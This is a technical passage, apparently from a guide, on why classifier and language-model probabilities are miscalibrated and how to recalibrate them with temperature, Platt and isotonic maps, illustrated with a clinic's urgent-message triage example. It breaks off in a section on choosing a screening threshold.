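Most classifiers learn by minimising a penalty, or loss, on training cases. The usual choice is log loss, which is proper, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data would output the true probabilities. Developers often change the loss when positives are rare, and many of these changes move the predicted probabilities away from the true ones.

One common change is to give positive cases more weight. If each positive counts w times, the expected loss for a case with true probability η is

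−(wη ln p + (1 − η) ln(1 − p))

The expected weighted loss is lowest at p = wη / (wη + 1 − η), where η is the true probability of a positive and w is the weight on positives, so weighting multiplies the odds by w. At a base rate of 10%, a weight of 9 makes positives and negatives count equally overall. A message with a true risk of 0.01 then gets a predicted probability of 0.08, one with a risk of 0.10 gets 0.50, and one with a risk of 0.50 gets 0.90.

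The shift does not change the order of the cases, so AUROC does not reveal it. Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the shift with η = p / (p + w(1 − p)), at least if training has come close to its target. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) develops a correction of this general kind and tests it on a model for detecting pneumonia.

Including each positive case nine times in the training data has the same effect as giving it a weight of 9, and deleting most of the negatives has a similar effect. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured the damage to models' probabilities on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and again after balancing positives and negatives by copying positives, deleting negatives, or using SMOTE, which creates artificial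 positives by interpolating between real ones.

Balancing did not improve discrimination. AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Even the smallest increase is more than three times the difference between S and L.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) also reports that more copying or interpolation damages the probabilities more. A formula based on the changed base rate repaired the probabilities after negatives were deleted. It failed for SMOTE because artificial cases change what positives look like as well as how common they are.

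Researchers have often missed this problem because they didn't measure it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 empirical studies on SMOTE, none of which reported a calibration measure.

Focal loss, which was used in training the hint gates, multiplies the log penalty by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and γ is a positive number the developer chooses. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that minimizing the expected focal loss still gives the best labels, but generally not the true probabilities.

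For a yes-or-no question, focal loss pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With γ = 2, a case with a true risk of 0.91 gets a probability of 0.70, and a case with a true risk of 0.024 gets 0.20. When positives are rare, most probabilities are therefore too high. The worst RoBERTa-large gate also errs in this direction. With more than two options, focal loss can also cause overconfidence when the top probability is low. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived a formula that recovers the true probabilities without changing the predicted labels.

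Asymmetric loss reduces the penalty more for negatives than for positives, so it can change the predicted labels as well as the probabilities. With γ = 2 and the reduction applied only to negatives, a case with a true risk of 0.37 gets a probability of 0.50, the usual threshold for a yes.

Training too long can make a model overconfident even with a proper loss. Suppose a model gives 0.953 to the correct answer on every training case, for a log loss of 0.049. It already classifies every case correctly, but doubling its logits raises the probability to 0.998 and lowers the loss to 0.002. If the model is equally confident on new cases but right on only 90% of them, doubling the logits raises its log loss on those cases from 0.35 to 0.60, while its accuracy stays at 90%.

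In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that large image classifiers could keep becoming more accurate while their log loss on new cases got worse. Focal loss can sometimes help such a network because it pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which partly offsets the network's overconfidence.

### Post-training pushes answers to the extremes

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, using log loss. Developers then usually train the resulting base model to follow instructions, first on example answers and often later with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating good answers.

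Rewards for correct answers can drive token probabilities to 0 or 1. Suppose yes is the right answer for 70% of the messages of some kind, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it writes yes with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, although the true risk is 0.7. As with accuracy, the best q depends only on whether the true risk is above or below 0.5.

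*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Each model received ten facts about an American survey respondent, such as age and occupation, and had to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The facts don't determine the answer, so a good forecaster would often give a probability well away from 0 and 1. The researchers took the probabilities from the answer tokens for 160,000 people. In the results below, "spread" means the standard deviation of these probabilities.

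| Model | ECE: base, tuned | AUROC: base, tuned | Spread: base, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.14, 0.63 | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.04, 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.04, 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25, 0.32 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.37 |
| Yi 34B | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.20, 0.34 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.06, 0.42 |
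| Llama 3 70B | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.14, 0.42 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.10, 0.48 |

Instruction tuning raised ECE in six of the eight pairs, although AUROC improved or stayed the same in all eight. Most base models gave scores close to 0.5 and were underconfident, while most tuned models gave scores near 0 or 1 and were overconfident. The two versions of Llama 3 70B have the same AUROC, but the base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.21.

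The base version of Gemma 2B has the lowest ECE, but its probabilities are among the least informative. Its scores hardly vary, and its AUROC is only 0.62. Its Brier score is 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.23 for a forecast that gives everyone the base rate of about 37%.

Cruz and colleagues also found that the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. Several tuned models gave Black respondents lower scores than Asian or white respondents with the same observed frequency of high income. For the tuned Mixtral 8x22B, the average gap between Asian and Black respondents was 0.17. A single reliability diagram for the whole population would not show this difference.

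Most later researchers agree that post-training harms calibration. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that instruction tuning could raise confidence in several languages without a matching gain in accuracy.

The chat format can add to the problem. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked models to judge the same answers presented either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. Rasmussen and Qin report that confidence was up to 26% higher for the model's own replies. A clinic that asks a model to check a label might therefore get a different probability depending on whether the label appears in the user's message or in the model's reply.

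### How the user asks can change the probability

Models that write their confidence as a number often use only a few values. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small models grade 1,200 conversations in which students explained their reasoning in mathematics. Many conversations had two criteria, so each model made 2,100 decisions about whether a student had met a criterion. After each decision, the model stated the probability that the decision was right. AUROC in this table is the chance that a correct decision has higher confidence than a wrong one.

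| Model | Accuracy | Distinct confidence values | AUROC for correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 91.7% | 13 | 0.857 |
| Gemini Lite | 89.5% | 3 | 0.678 |
| GPT Nano | 88.2% | 36 | 0.757 |

Gemini Lite was more accurate than GPT Nano, but its confidence was less useful for finding mistakes. Its average confidence was 0.994 when three human graders agreed and 0.980 when they disagreed. Because it used only three confidence values, a user can choose between only two cut-offs that send some grades for review but not all. Using more values does not guarantee more useful confidence, since GPT Nano used almost three times as many as Claude Haiku and separated errors from correct grades less well.

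This difference mattered when Burleigh simulated a system that passed low-confidence grades to a larger model from the same company. With Claude Haiku, the system came close to the larger model's agreement with human graders at 76% lower cost. With Gemini Lite, no confidence cut-off raised agreement to the larger model's level.

Large models can have the same weakness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's writing and state their confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Three others, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to report higher confidence when they were wrong. The confidence scores were more useful for identifying which model had answered than for telling whether the answer was right.

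Written confidence can work well on other tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions, and confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But asking for confidence in equivalent wordings changed the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. At a threshold of 0.8, this reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions, although the answers were fixed.

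Probabilities from answer tokens also depend on how they are calculated. Rasmussen and Qin studied quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They tested models with 7 billion parameters on sorting sentences from medical abstracts into five categories, such as methods and results.

Two of their set-ups had almost the same accuracy, 69.1% and 69.5%, but very different ECEs, 0.270 and 0.104. They differed in the model and the prompt. One used an instruction-tuned Mistral, and the other used BioMistral, which had extra training on medical papers. Both used the full 16-bit versions, so quantisation can't explain the difference in ECE. Storing the same models in 8 bits changed each set-up's ECE by less than 0.01.

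The calculation mattered much more. Each category name is three to five tokens long, so a program has to combine several token probabilities into one score. It can add their logarithms, or average them so that long names are not at a disadvantage.

| Set-up | Accuracy: sum, average | ECE: sum, average | Brier score: sum, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 69.1%, 69.4% | 0.270, 0.041 | 0.571, 0.468 |
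| BioMistral | 69.5%, 69.7% | 0.104, 0.296 | 0.448, 0.562 |

Averaging token scores instead of summing them reverses which model looks better calibrated, with almost no effect on accuracy. This is probably because averaging shrinks the differences between scores. Suppose two names have four tokens each, and their summed scores differ by 4. The softmax formula gives the higher-scoring name a probability of 0.98. After averaging, the scores differ by 1 and the probability falls to 0.73. Lowering the probability this way improves the calibration of an overconfident model but worsens it for a model that was already close to calibrated.

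The shrinking works much like temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, so the reversal might disappear if both models were recalibrated under each method. Rasmussen and Qin did not test this, and they had used test examples to help choose the two prompts. Their results show that a calibration figure depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt and the code that computes the score.

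Single-letter codes avoid the problem of unequal lengths, but in five of the nine set-ups that used them, BioMistral gave the same label to all 2,000 sentences.

### Bigger models are not always better calibrated

Cruz and colleagues found that ECE did not fall steadily as models grew, though AUROC tended to rise. The tuned Mistral 7B had a lower ECE than the tuned Llama 3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. The Chinese decision models improved on both proper scoring rules as they grew, so how size affects the probabilities probably depends on the training and the task.

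Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can give worse probabilities. They had about 30 models forecast quantities, such as the number of measles cases several weeks ahead. Each forecast consisted of five values. The model put the chance of the outcome falling below the lowest value at 10%, and below the highest at 90%.

The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier penalties for predicting whether the outcome will exceed each possible value. Suppose two models both give an 80% chance of more than 1,000 cases. One gives a 10% chance of more than 5,000, and the other gives a 10% chance of more than 50,000. If there are 800 cases, both models get the same Brier score for predicting whether there will be more than 1,000. But the second model's CRPS includes a penalty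 of at least 0.1² for every value between 5,000 and 50,000, which adds up to at least 450.

The table shows Spearman correlations between forecast quality and an index of general capability. A positive number means that more capable models did better.

| Forecast | Scoring rule | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
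| Strategy game, yes/no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Simulated epidemic that later declines | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Steady growth with a similar drop | CRPS | +0.61 |
| Measles in American states, 20 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.41 |
| American house prices, 36 months ahead | CRPS | −0.67 |

More capable models did worse on series that grew at an accelerating rate and could then reverse. They recognised the growth and projected it further, so their 90% values were far too high when it stopped. Merrill and colleagues also converted the game forecasts into answers to yes/no questions, each with a single threshold, and on these the more capable models did better. The thresholds were too low to reveal the errors at the top of the range.

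Capability and size are different, so the researchers also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. Larger size and post-training each made forecasts of simulated epidemics worse, and the two effects reinforced each other. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped only sometimes. It changed the correlation for covid-19 cases from −0.49 to +0.39 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

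Capable models did better at yes-or-no screening, so these results don't show that a clinic should avoid them for that task. The results matter more if the clinic asks a model how many urgent messages to expect during an outbreak. Merrill and colleagues chose the covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because a reversal had already happened, so those tests can't show how common the problem is. They didn't select the measles seasons that way, and the effect still appeared.

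### What models learn from confidence training

Since the confidence that models state in writing is often poor, a developer might train a model to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict the probability that its original version had given to the correct option.

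Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with this target (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics excluded from training. Part of the gain may come from reading the trained estimates from an added output layer instead of from generated text. The correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates were calibrated.

The researchers then asked what the trained estimates were based on. They compared accuracy with consistency, which measures how strongly a model's probabilities concentrate on a few options. It is 0 when all options have the same probability and 1 when one option has all of it:

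consistency = 1 − H / ln K

Here K is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy on that question is 0.01.

On arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, the estimates followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics that were absent from training, its estimates followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

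The estimates of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. Over 38,581 test questions, the estimates moved closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

Consistency is still useful, because a good model is usually right when its probabilities are concentrated on one answer. But it can't expose a wrong answer to which the model gives high probability. Asking the same question several times has the same limitation. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three additional answers all agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

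Confidence training is most promising when the developer has labelled examples similar to the cases the model will screen. If a clinic's patients start writing about a new illness, the confidence scores may stay high while the model's labels become less accurate.

### What to check before collecting labels

The clinic can ask a model's maker about the training loss, the weight on positive cases and the share of positives in the training data. It can also ask whether the model had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and how the software turns tokens into a probability. If the maker discloses these details, the clinic can infer the likely direction of the errors and use the weight on positive cases to make a first correction.

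A few hundred unlabelled messages can reveal other problems:

- Few distinct values, or scores that crowd around one number, leave little room to separate cases.
- Large changes after rewording the question or reversing the options mean that the probabilities depend on details unrelated to the patient.
- An average score of 0.30 at a clinic where about 10% of messages are urgent means that the probabilities are too high overall.

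A good result on the last check proves little, because S would pass it.

Only labelled messages can show how many patients with a score of 0.02 need urgent care. Estimating grouping loss takes even more labels, because every subgroup needs enough cases in each score range. In the breathlessness example, each observed frequency comes from 40 messages and has a margin of error of about 0.13. The labelled messages should also include kinds of patients that were rare in the model's training data, since grouping loss and misplaced confidence are most likely for them.

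## Recalibrating a model that ranks cases well

A clinic with some labelled messages can often repair a model's probabilities without changing the model. Recalibration adds a function, or map, that converts each score into a better probability. If 55% of the messages that S scores 0.98 are urgent, the map returns 0.55 for that score. Recalibration helps most with models like S, which rank messages well but give inaccurate probabilities.

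### Fit on some cases, test on others

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the software that computes the score. A change to any of them can change the scores, and the clinic would then need a new map.
2. Draw messages at random from the clinic's own inbox and ask a doctor to label them. Messages that the model saw in training won't do, because its scores on them are usually too good.
3. Set some of the labelled messages aside. Fit the map on the rest, usually by choosing the one with the lowest log loss.
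4. Calculate the Brier score and log loss on the messages set aside, with and without the map, and keep the map only if it helps.

When labels are scarce, the clinic can use cross-fitting. It divides the messages into five parts, fits a map on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Each message then has a probability from a map fitted without that message's label. All messages from one patient should go in the same part.

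### Three kinds of map

The two simplest maps work on the odds, p/(1 − p), or on their logarithm, the logit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a logit back into a probability.

**Temperature scaling** has one parameter, T:

p′ = σ(logit(p) / T)

Temperature scaling divides the model's logit by a temperature T, which raises the odds to the power 1/T. A score of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1, so a temperature of 2 gives odds of 7 to 1, or 0.875. Temperatures above 1 pull probabilities towards 0.5 and correct overconfidence, while temperatures below 1 push them away. A score of 0.5 doesn't change and no other score crosses it, so labels at that threshold stay the same. With more than two options, the method divides every option's logit by T before applying the softmax formula. Anyone who has only the probabilities can raise each to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to 1.

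*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized temperature scaling. For one large network that sorted images into 100 categories, the method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013.

**Platt scaling** has two parameters:

p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

The slope a has the same effect as 1/T, and the intercept b moves all the probabilities up or down. Platt scaling can therefore correct a model whose probabilities are too high everywhere, which temperature scaling cannot do.

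**Isotonic regression** fits a curve that never falls, using the merging algorithm that Dimitriadis and colleagues apply in their reliability diagrams. The curve is a staircase, and a new case's probability is the height of the step at its score. Apart from never falling, the curve can take any shape, so the method can correct errors that the two formulas cannot, but it needs more data.

Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so anyone using the first two methods must move these scores slightly inwards before fitting. The size of this adjustment affects the fitted parameters, so it should be saved as part of the map.

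### Model S after recalibration

The clinic can fit all three maps to S's 1,000 messages. The best temperature is 1.97, and the best Platt parameters are a = 0.41 and b = −1.04. The middle columns show what each map returns for S's four scores.

| Map | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.999 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.058 | 0.28 |
| Temperature | 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.052 | 0.20 |
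| Platt | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.047 | 0.18 |
| Isotonic | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.925 | 0.046 | 0.17 |

L has a Brier score of 0.050 and a log loss of 0.18. Isotonic regression returns the observed frequency in each group and gives S better scores than L on both measures. Platt scaling does too, though the log losses, 0.175 for S and 0.181 for L, both round to 0.18.

After temperature scaling, S's probabilities are still worse than L's because S's errors are lopsided. A temperature high enough to lower 0.98 to 0.55 would also raise 0.001 to 0.41. Even with the best compromise temperature, S assigns a probability of 0.88 to a group of messages when only 55% of them are urgent.

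None of the maps changes S's labels at a threshold of 0.5, so its accuracy remains 94.0%. L is already calibrated on these messages, so a map would not improve it.

The scores in the table are slightly better than they would be on new messages, because the same messages were used for fitting and scoring. On new messages, errors in the four estimated frequencies add to the Brier score. A frequency o estimated from nₖ messages has a variance of o(1 − o)/nₖ. Weighting each group by its share of the n labelled messages and summing gives Σ o(1 − o)/n, which is 0.40/n for S. The increase is 0.0004 with 1,000 labels but about 0.004 with 100, which is most of S's lead of 0.005 over L.

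A clinic with no labels should therefore prefer L's probabilities, while one with several hundred should prefer S's.

### How many labels each method needs

A flexible map can fit the noise in a small sample. Khan and Misri (2026) measured this in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* for Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters, on 1,065 synthetic questions. They sorted the questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a separate map for each group and averaged the four ECEs for the top option.

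| Map | ECE on the fitting data | ECE on held-out data | Held-out ECE, average of 10 splits | Labels per group to cut ECE by over a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.143 | | |
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 10 |
| Platt | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 20 |
| Isotonic | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 80 |

Isotonic regression looks perfect on the data used to fit it, which is why step 4 of the procedure matters. Temperature scaling hardly overfits, but it stops improving early. Its ECE fell only from 0.089 with 10 labels per group to 0.078 with 320, compared with 0.046 for Platt scaling at 320. The held-out figures vary between splits partly because one group had only 25 questions.

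Platt scaling can fail badly in a small group. If the scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, a steeper curve always lowers the log loss, so no finite slope fits best. In one of Khan and Misri's groups, the slope reached almost 80,000 before they limited the size of each step in the fitting program.

Using a single map for all questions made Laya's calibration worse. Its probabilities were too high by 0.22 on questions with twelve options, which needed a temperature of 4.20, and too low by 0.05 on questions with three to five options, which needed 0.75. A shared temperature of 2.43 raised the ECE over all questions from 0.073 to 0.173. A clinic that asks a model several different questions should check whether each needs its own map.

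Screening usually takes more labels than these figures suggest, because positives are rare. Laya was right on about 70% of the questions, so even a small sample contained both outcomes. If 10% of messages are urgent, a sample of 80 includes about eight urgent ones. With 100 messages, even the overall odds of urgency are uncertain by a factor of nearly 2 in either direction, and with 400 that factor falls to about 1.4. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 cases.

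### Which method works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recalibration methods, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. For yes-or-no tasks, the best three methods on average were Platt scaling on logits and two close relatives with an extra parameter, all of which fit smooth curves with few parameters. Plain isotonic regression and binning methods did worse. In 832 of the experiments, which used older kinds of model on tabular data, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities alone. The benchmark did not include language models.

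Two smaller studies found that isotonic regression worked better. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports that it was best in 18 of 20 conditions on synthetic data, with an ECE 22% lower on average than Platt scaling's. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Berta and colleagues compared methods by Brier score and warn that binned ECE favours step-shaped maps even when they make the predictions worse overall.

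*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which customers will leave a phone company, and isotonic regression recalibrated four of them best. Temperature scaling failed on models trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Those models' scores clustered near both ends of the scale. Such weighting multiplies the odds by a constant, which temperature scaling cannot undo because it has no intercept.

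Platt scaling is a sensible first choice for a yes-or-no screen with a few hundred labels. If the clinic has a thousand or more labels, isotonic regression is also worth trying, and the clinic can use the test on held-out cases to choose between the two.

### Jev as a relevance scorer

In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked Jev to rate how relevant a passage was to a search query on a four-level scale. They added the probabilities of the top two levels and compared the sum with human assessors' judgments. Jev was overconfident on 2,786 query-passage pairs from a 2021 test collection. Only 66% of the pairs it scored above 0.9 were relevant. It gave 1,006 pairs a score of exactly 0 or 1 and was wrong on 158 of them.

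The researchers then fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 pairs from 2019 and applied it unchanged to the 2021 pairs, which had new queries and a new set of passages. Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100 and its log loss from 1.32 to 0.48. The researchers did the same for other models, including two open decision models and MiniLM, a small model built for ordering search results.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score before | Brier score after |
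|---|---|---|---|
| Decider, 27 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.192 | 0.144 |
| Jev | 0.861 | 0.213 | 0.147 |
| Clef-flash, 9 billion parameters | 0.836 | 0.202 | 0.172 |
| MiniLM | 0.766 | 0.476 | 0.188 |

Jev and Clef-flash show the same pattern as S and L. Clef-flash had the better Brier score before recalibration, but Jev discriminates better and had the better score afterward. After recalibration, these four models rank in the same order by Brier score as by AUROC.

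Recalibration also removed most of the effect of wording. With a simpler question that had two levels of relevance, Jev's Brier score was 0.322 instead of 0.213. Fitting a separate Platt map for each question lowered the scores to 0.156 and 0.147, respectively.

Recalibration did not fully correct the probabilities, since an ECE of 0.100 is still high for a test of this size. The 2,257 pairs used for fitting came from only 43 queries, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs would.

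### Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models for the chance that a late-stage cancer trial would run to completion. Of the 675 trials, 75.4% did, so a constant forecast at that rate would have a Brier score of 0.185. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the constant forecast, even though its AUROC was 0.767.

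Platt scaling with two-part cross-fitting cut DeepSeek's Brier score to 0.148 and its ECE from 0.219 to 0.024. The improvement was large because DeepSeek's answers contained information about the trials that its extreme probabilities had hidden. But its AUROC did not improve, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 without recalibration. No increasing map could have closed most of that gap, because such a map preserves the ranking of cases and Claude ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.923.

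DeepSeek's score after recalibration probably overstates how well it would forecast new trials. It could give the exact registry number for 46% of the trials from descriptions that left out the trial's name, so it may have remembered some outcomes. On 136 other trials that ended later, its AUROC was 0.574, compared with 0.716 on the original trials with the same kind of prompt. A recalibration map fitted on the original trials would therefore produce overconfident probabilities on the later ones.

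### What a map cannot do

A recalibration map gives the same output to every case with the same score, so it cannot separate tied cases. If DeepSeek answers 100 for two trials, both get the same recalibrated probability, even if their prospects differ greatly. Separating them requires a new score. Fezzi gave DeepSeek the same prompt six times for each of 150 trials, and for 21% of the trials the answer jumped between 0 and 100. Averaging several answers would separate some of the tied trials, but it would require more queries per trial.

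A recalibration map also cannot add discrimination. Platt and temperature scaling keep the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. The lowest Brier score a map can reach is what Berta and colleagues call the refinement error, the Brier score when each case is assigned the observed frequency of positives among cases with the same original score. For S it is 0.046, and no function of S's four scores can do better on these messages. A map that merges different scores can raise this minimum.

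Third, a map can stop working when the cases change. Khan and Misri's data came from seven sets of questions. When they fitted temperatures on six and applied them to the seventh, the average ECE of the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they mixed the sets. On two of the seven sets, the ECE rose.

Zhuang and colleagues also applied their 2019 map to four collections on other subjects, including covid-19 research and news. Jev's average Brier score worsened from 0.197 to 0.214 and its ECE from 0.175 to 0.206, but its log loss improved from 1.04 to 0.65. The log loss probably improved because the map moved Jev's probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 away from those extremes, which greatly reduces the penalty for wrong answers.

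Literature screening faces this problem constantly, because every systematic review has a new topic. Chan, He and Verspoor (2026), in *Temperature-based calibration of pretrained language models for automated systematic review screening*, trained two small language models, BERT and BioBERT, on a dataset of 8,608 reviews with more than 540,000 abstracts. They compared three ways of choosing a temperature:

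- Ordinary temperature scaling, with one value for everything, was best on topics like those in the training data.
- A version that calculates the temperature from additional fitted parameters tended to overfit.
- A version that sets the temperature for each review, according to how far its topic lies from the training topics, was best on unfamiliar ones.

All three versions improved on the original probabilities. The last is useful for a new review because measuring the distance requires no labels from it. But a temperature changes only how extreme the probabilities are. If relevant abstracts are much rarer in the new review, the probabilities also need to be lower overall.

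### Correcting for a new base rate

If the base rate is the only thing that has changed, the clinic can correct the probabilities without refitting the map. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a message is urgent are

P(message | urgent) / P(message | not urgent) × π / (1 − π)

where π is the base rate. Suppose urgent messages at a new clinic look like those at the old one, and so do non-urgent messages, but the base rate is π′. The first fraction stays the same, so

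new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

At a clinic where 10% of messages are urgent, a message with a recalibrated score of 0.55 has odds of 0.55/0.45 = 11/9 of being urgent. At a clinic where 1% are urgent, the base-rate odds are 1/99 instead of 1/9, which is 11 times lower. Dividing the message's odds by 11 gives 1/9, or a probability of 0.10.

Counting gives the same answer. S put 33 of the 100 urgent messages and 27 of the 900 others in its third group. Among 1,000 messages at the new clinic, 10 are urgent and 990 are not. At the same rates, the third group would contain about 3.3 urgent messages and 29.7 others, so the urgent share would be 3.3/33 = 0.10.

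The share of urgent messages in S's top group falls from 0.925 to 0.53. A clinic that copied the old recalibration map would expect 37 of 40 messages in that group to be urgent but would find about 21.

On the logit scale, the correction subtracts ln 11 = 2.40 from every score, which is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.40. The clinic needs to know only the new base rate, which it can estimate from a random sample of labelled messages. At a base rate of 1%, it would need about 1,000 messages to find ten urgent ones.

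The correction assumes that the starting probabilities are right. Applied to S's original 0.98, it gives 0.82 instead of 0.10. It also fails if the content of the messages changes. During an outbreak, more messages are urgent, but they also describe different symptoms, so the first fraction in the formula changes too. The clinic then needs new labels and a new map.

### Can a general-purpose model be calibrated for everyone?

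Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that the maker's promise of calibrated probabilities cannot hold in general, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mail. If they send Jev the same email and prompt, they get the same probability, whatever the rest of their mail looks like. That probability can be calibrated for one company and not for the other. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well and fitting Platt scaling on a few hundred of one's own labelled examples.

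A defender of general-purpose models can answer that a model can stay calibrated on different data. If a model gave every message its true probability of being urgent, it would be calibrated at every clinic, whatever mix of messages each received, because every message given 0.7 would have a 70% chance of being urgent. Molas's argument holds only if the same input carries different risks for different users. This does happen, since a message about a tight chest is more likely to be urgent at a heart clinic than at a student health service. But the heart clinic can describe its patients and give its base rate in the prompt. The two clinics would then be sending different inputs, and one model could give each the right probability.

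This reply rebuts the claim that universal calibration is impossible, but it assumes a nearly perfect model. The model that gave every chest-pain message 0.5 was calibrated only because young patients, with a risk of 0.1, and older ones, with a risk of 0.9, were equally common. At a clinic where only a fifth of these patients are older, 26% of the messages would be urgent, so 0.5 would be far too high. The calibration of any model that misses such differences depends on the mix of cases, even if each patient's risk is the same everywhere.

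Models also don't reliably use the information in a prompt. Molas cites posts in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads. In the relevance study, Jev's Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322 depending on how the question was worded, but no wording came close to the 0.147 that Platt scaling achieved.

The relevance study partly supports both sides. Jev's overconfidence was similar enough in 2019 and 2021 that one map worked for both years, so some of its error recurs across different data, and that part could be corrected once for many users. But the same map worsened the average Brier score on four collections about other subjects. Jev's calibration also varied widely across the public datasets that Deußer and colleagues tested it on.

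Molas is therefore right that a maker's claim of calibration is no substitute for a test on the user's own cases, though "can't" is too strong. A few hundred labels may also be too few when positives are rare, since 300 messages at a base rate of 10% include only about 30 urgent ones. The same warning applies to models a clinic has recalibrated itself, because the map that corrects S at one clinic would give far too many patients a high risk at another where urgent messages are a tenth as common.

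## Choosing a model and a threshold for high-stakes screening

The clinic can now measure both models and repair S, but it still has to pick one and set a threshold. The right choice depends on how the nurses will use the scores, so the clinic should decide that before comparing S and L.

### What will staff do with the scores?

If staff review a fixed number of cases, they need only a good ordering. Suppose the nurses can call back 100 of every 1,000 patients, starting with the highest score. S's top 100 messages include 70 urgent ones. L's top 100 include about 63, because 60 of those 100 are drawn at random from the 80 messages tied at 0.4875. With 120 call-backs, L's list yields 73 urgent messages and S's about 72. A buyer should therefore compare how many positive cases each model finds within the number that staff can review. Flores and colleagues show that when this number is fixed,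 the same model is best on precision, recall and total cost, since the models can differ only in how many positives they put on the list. They recommend AUROC or AUPRC when the number varies.

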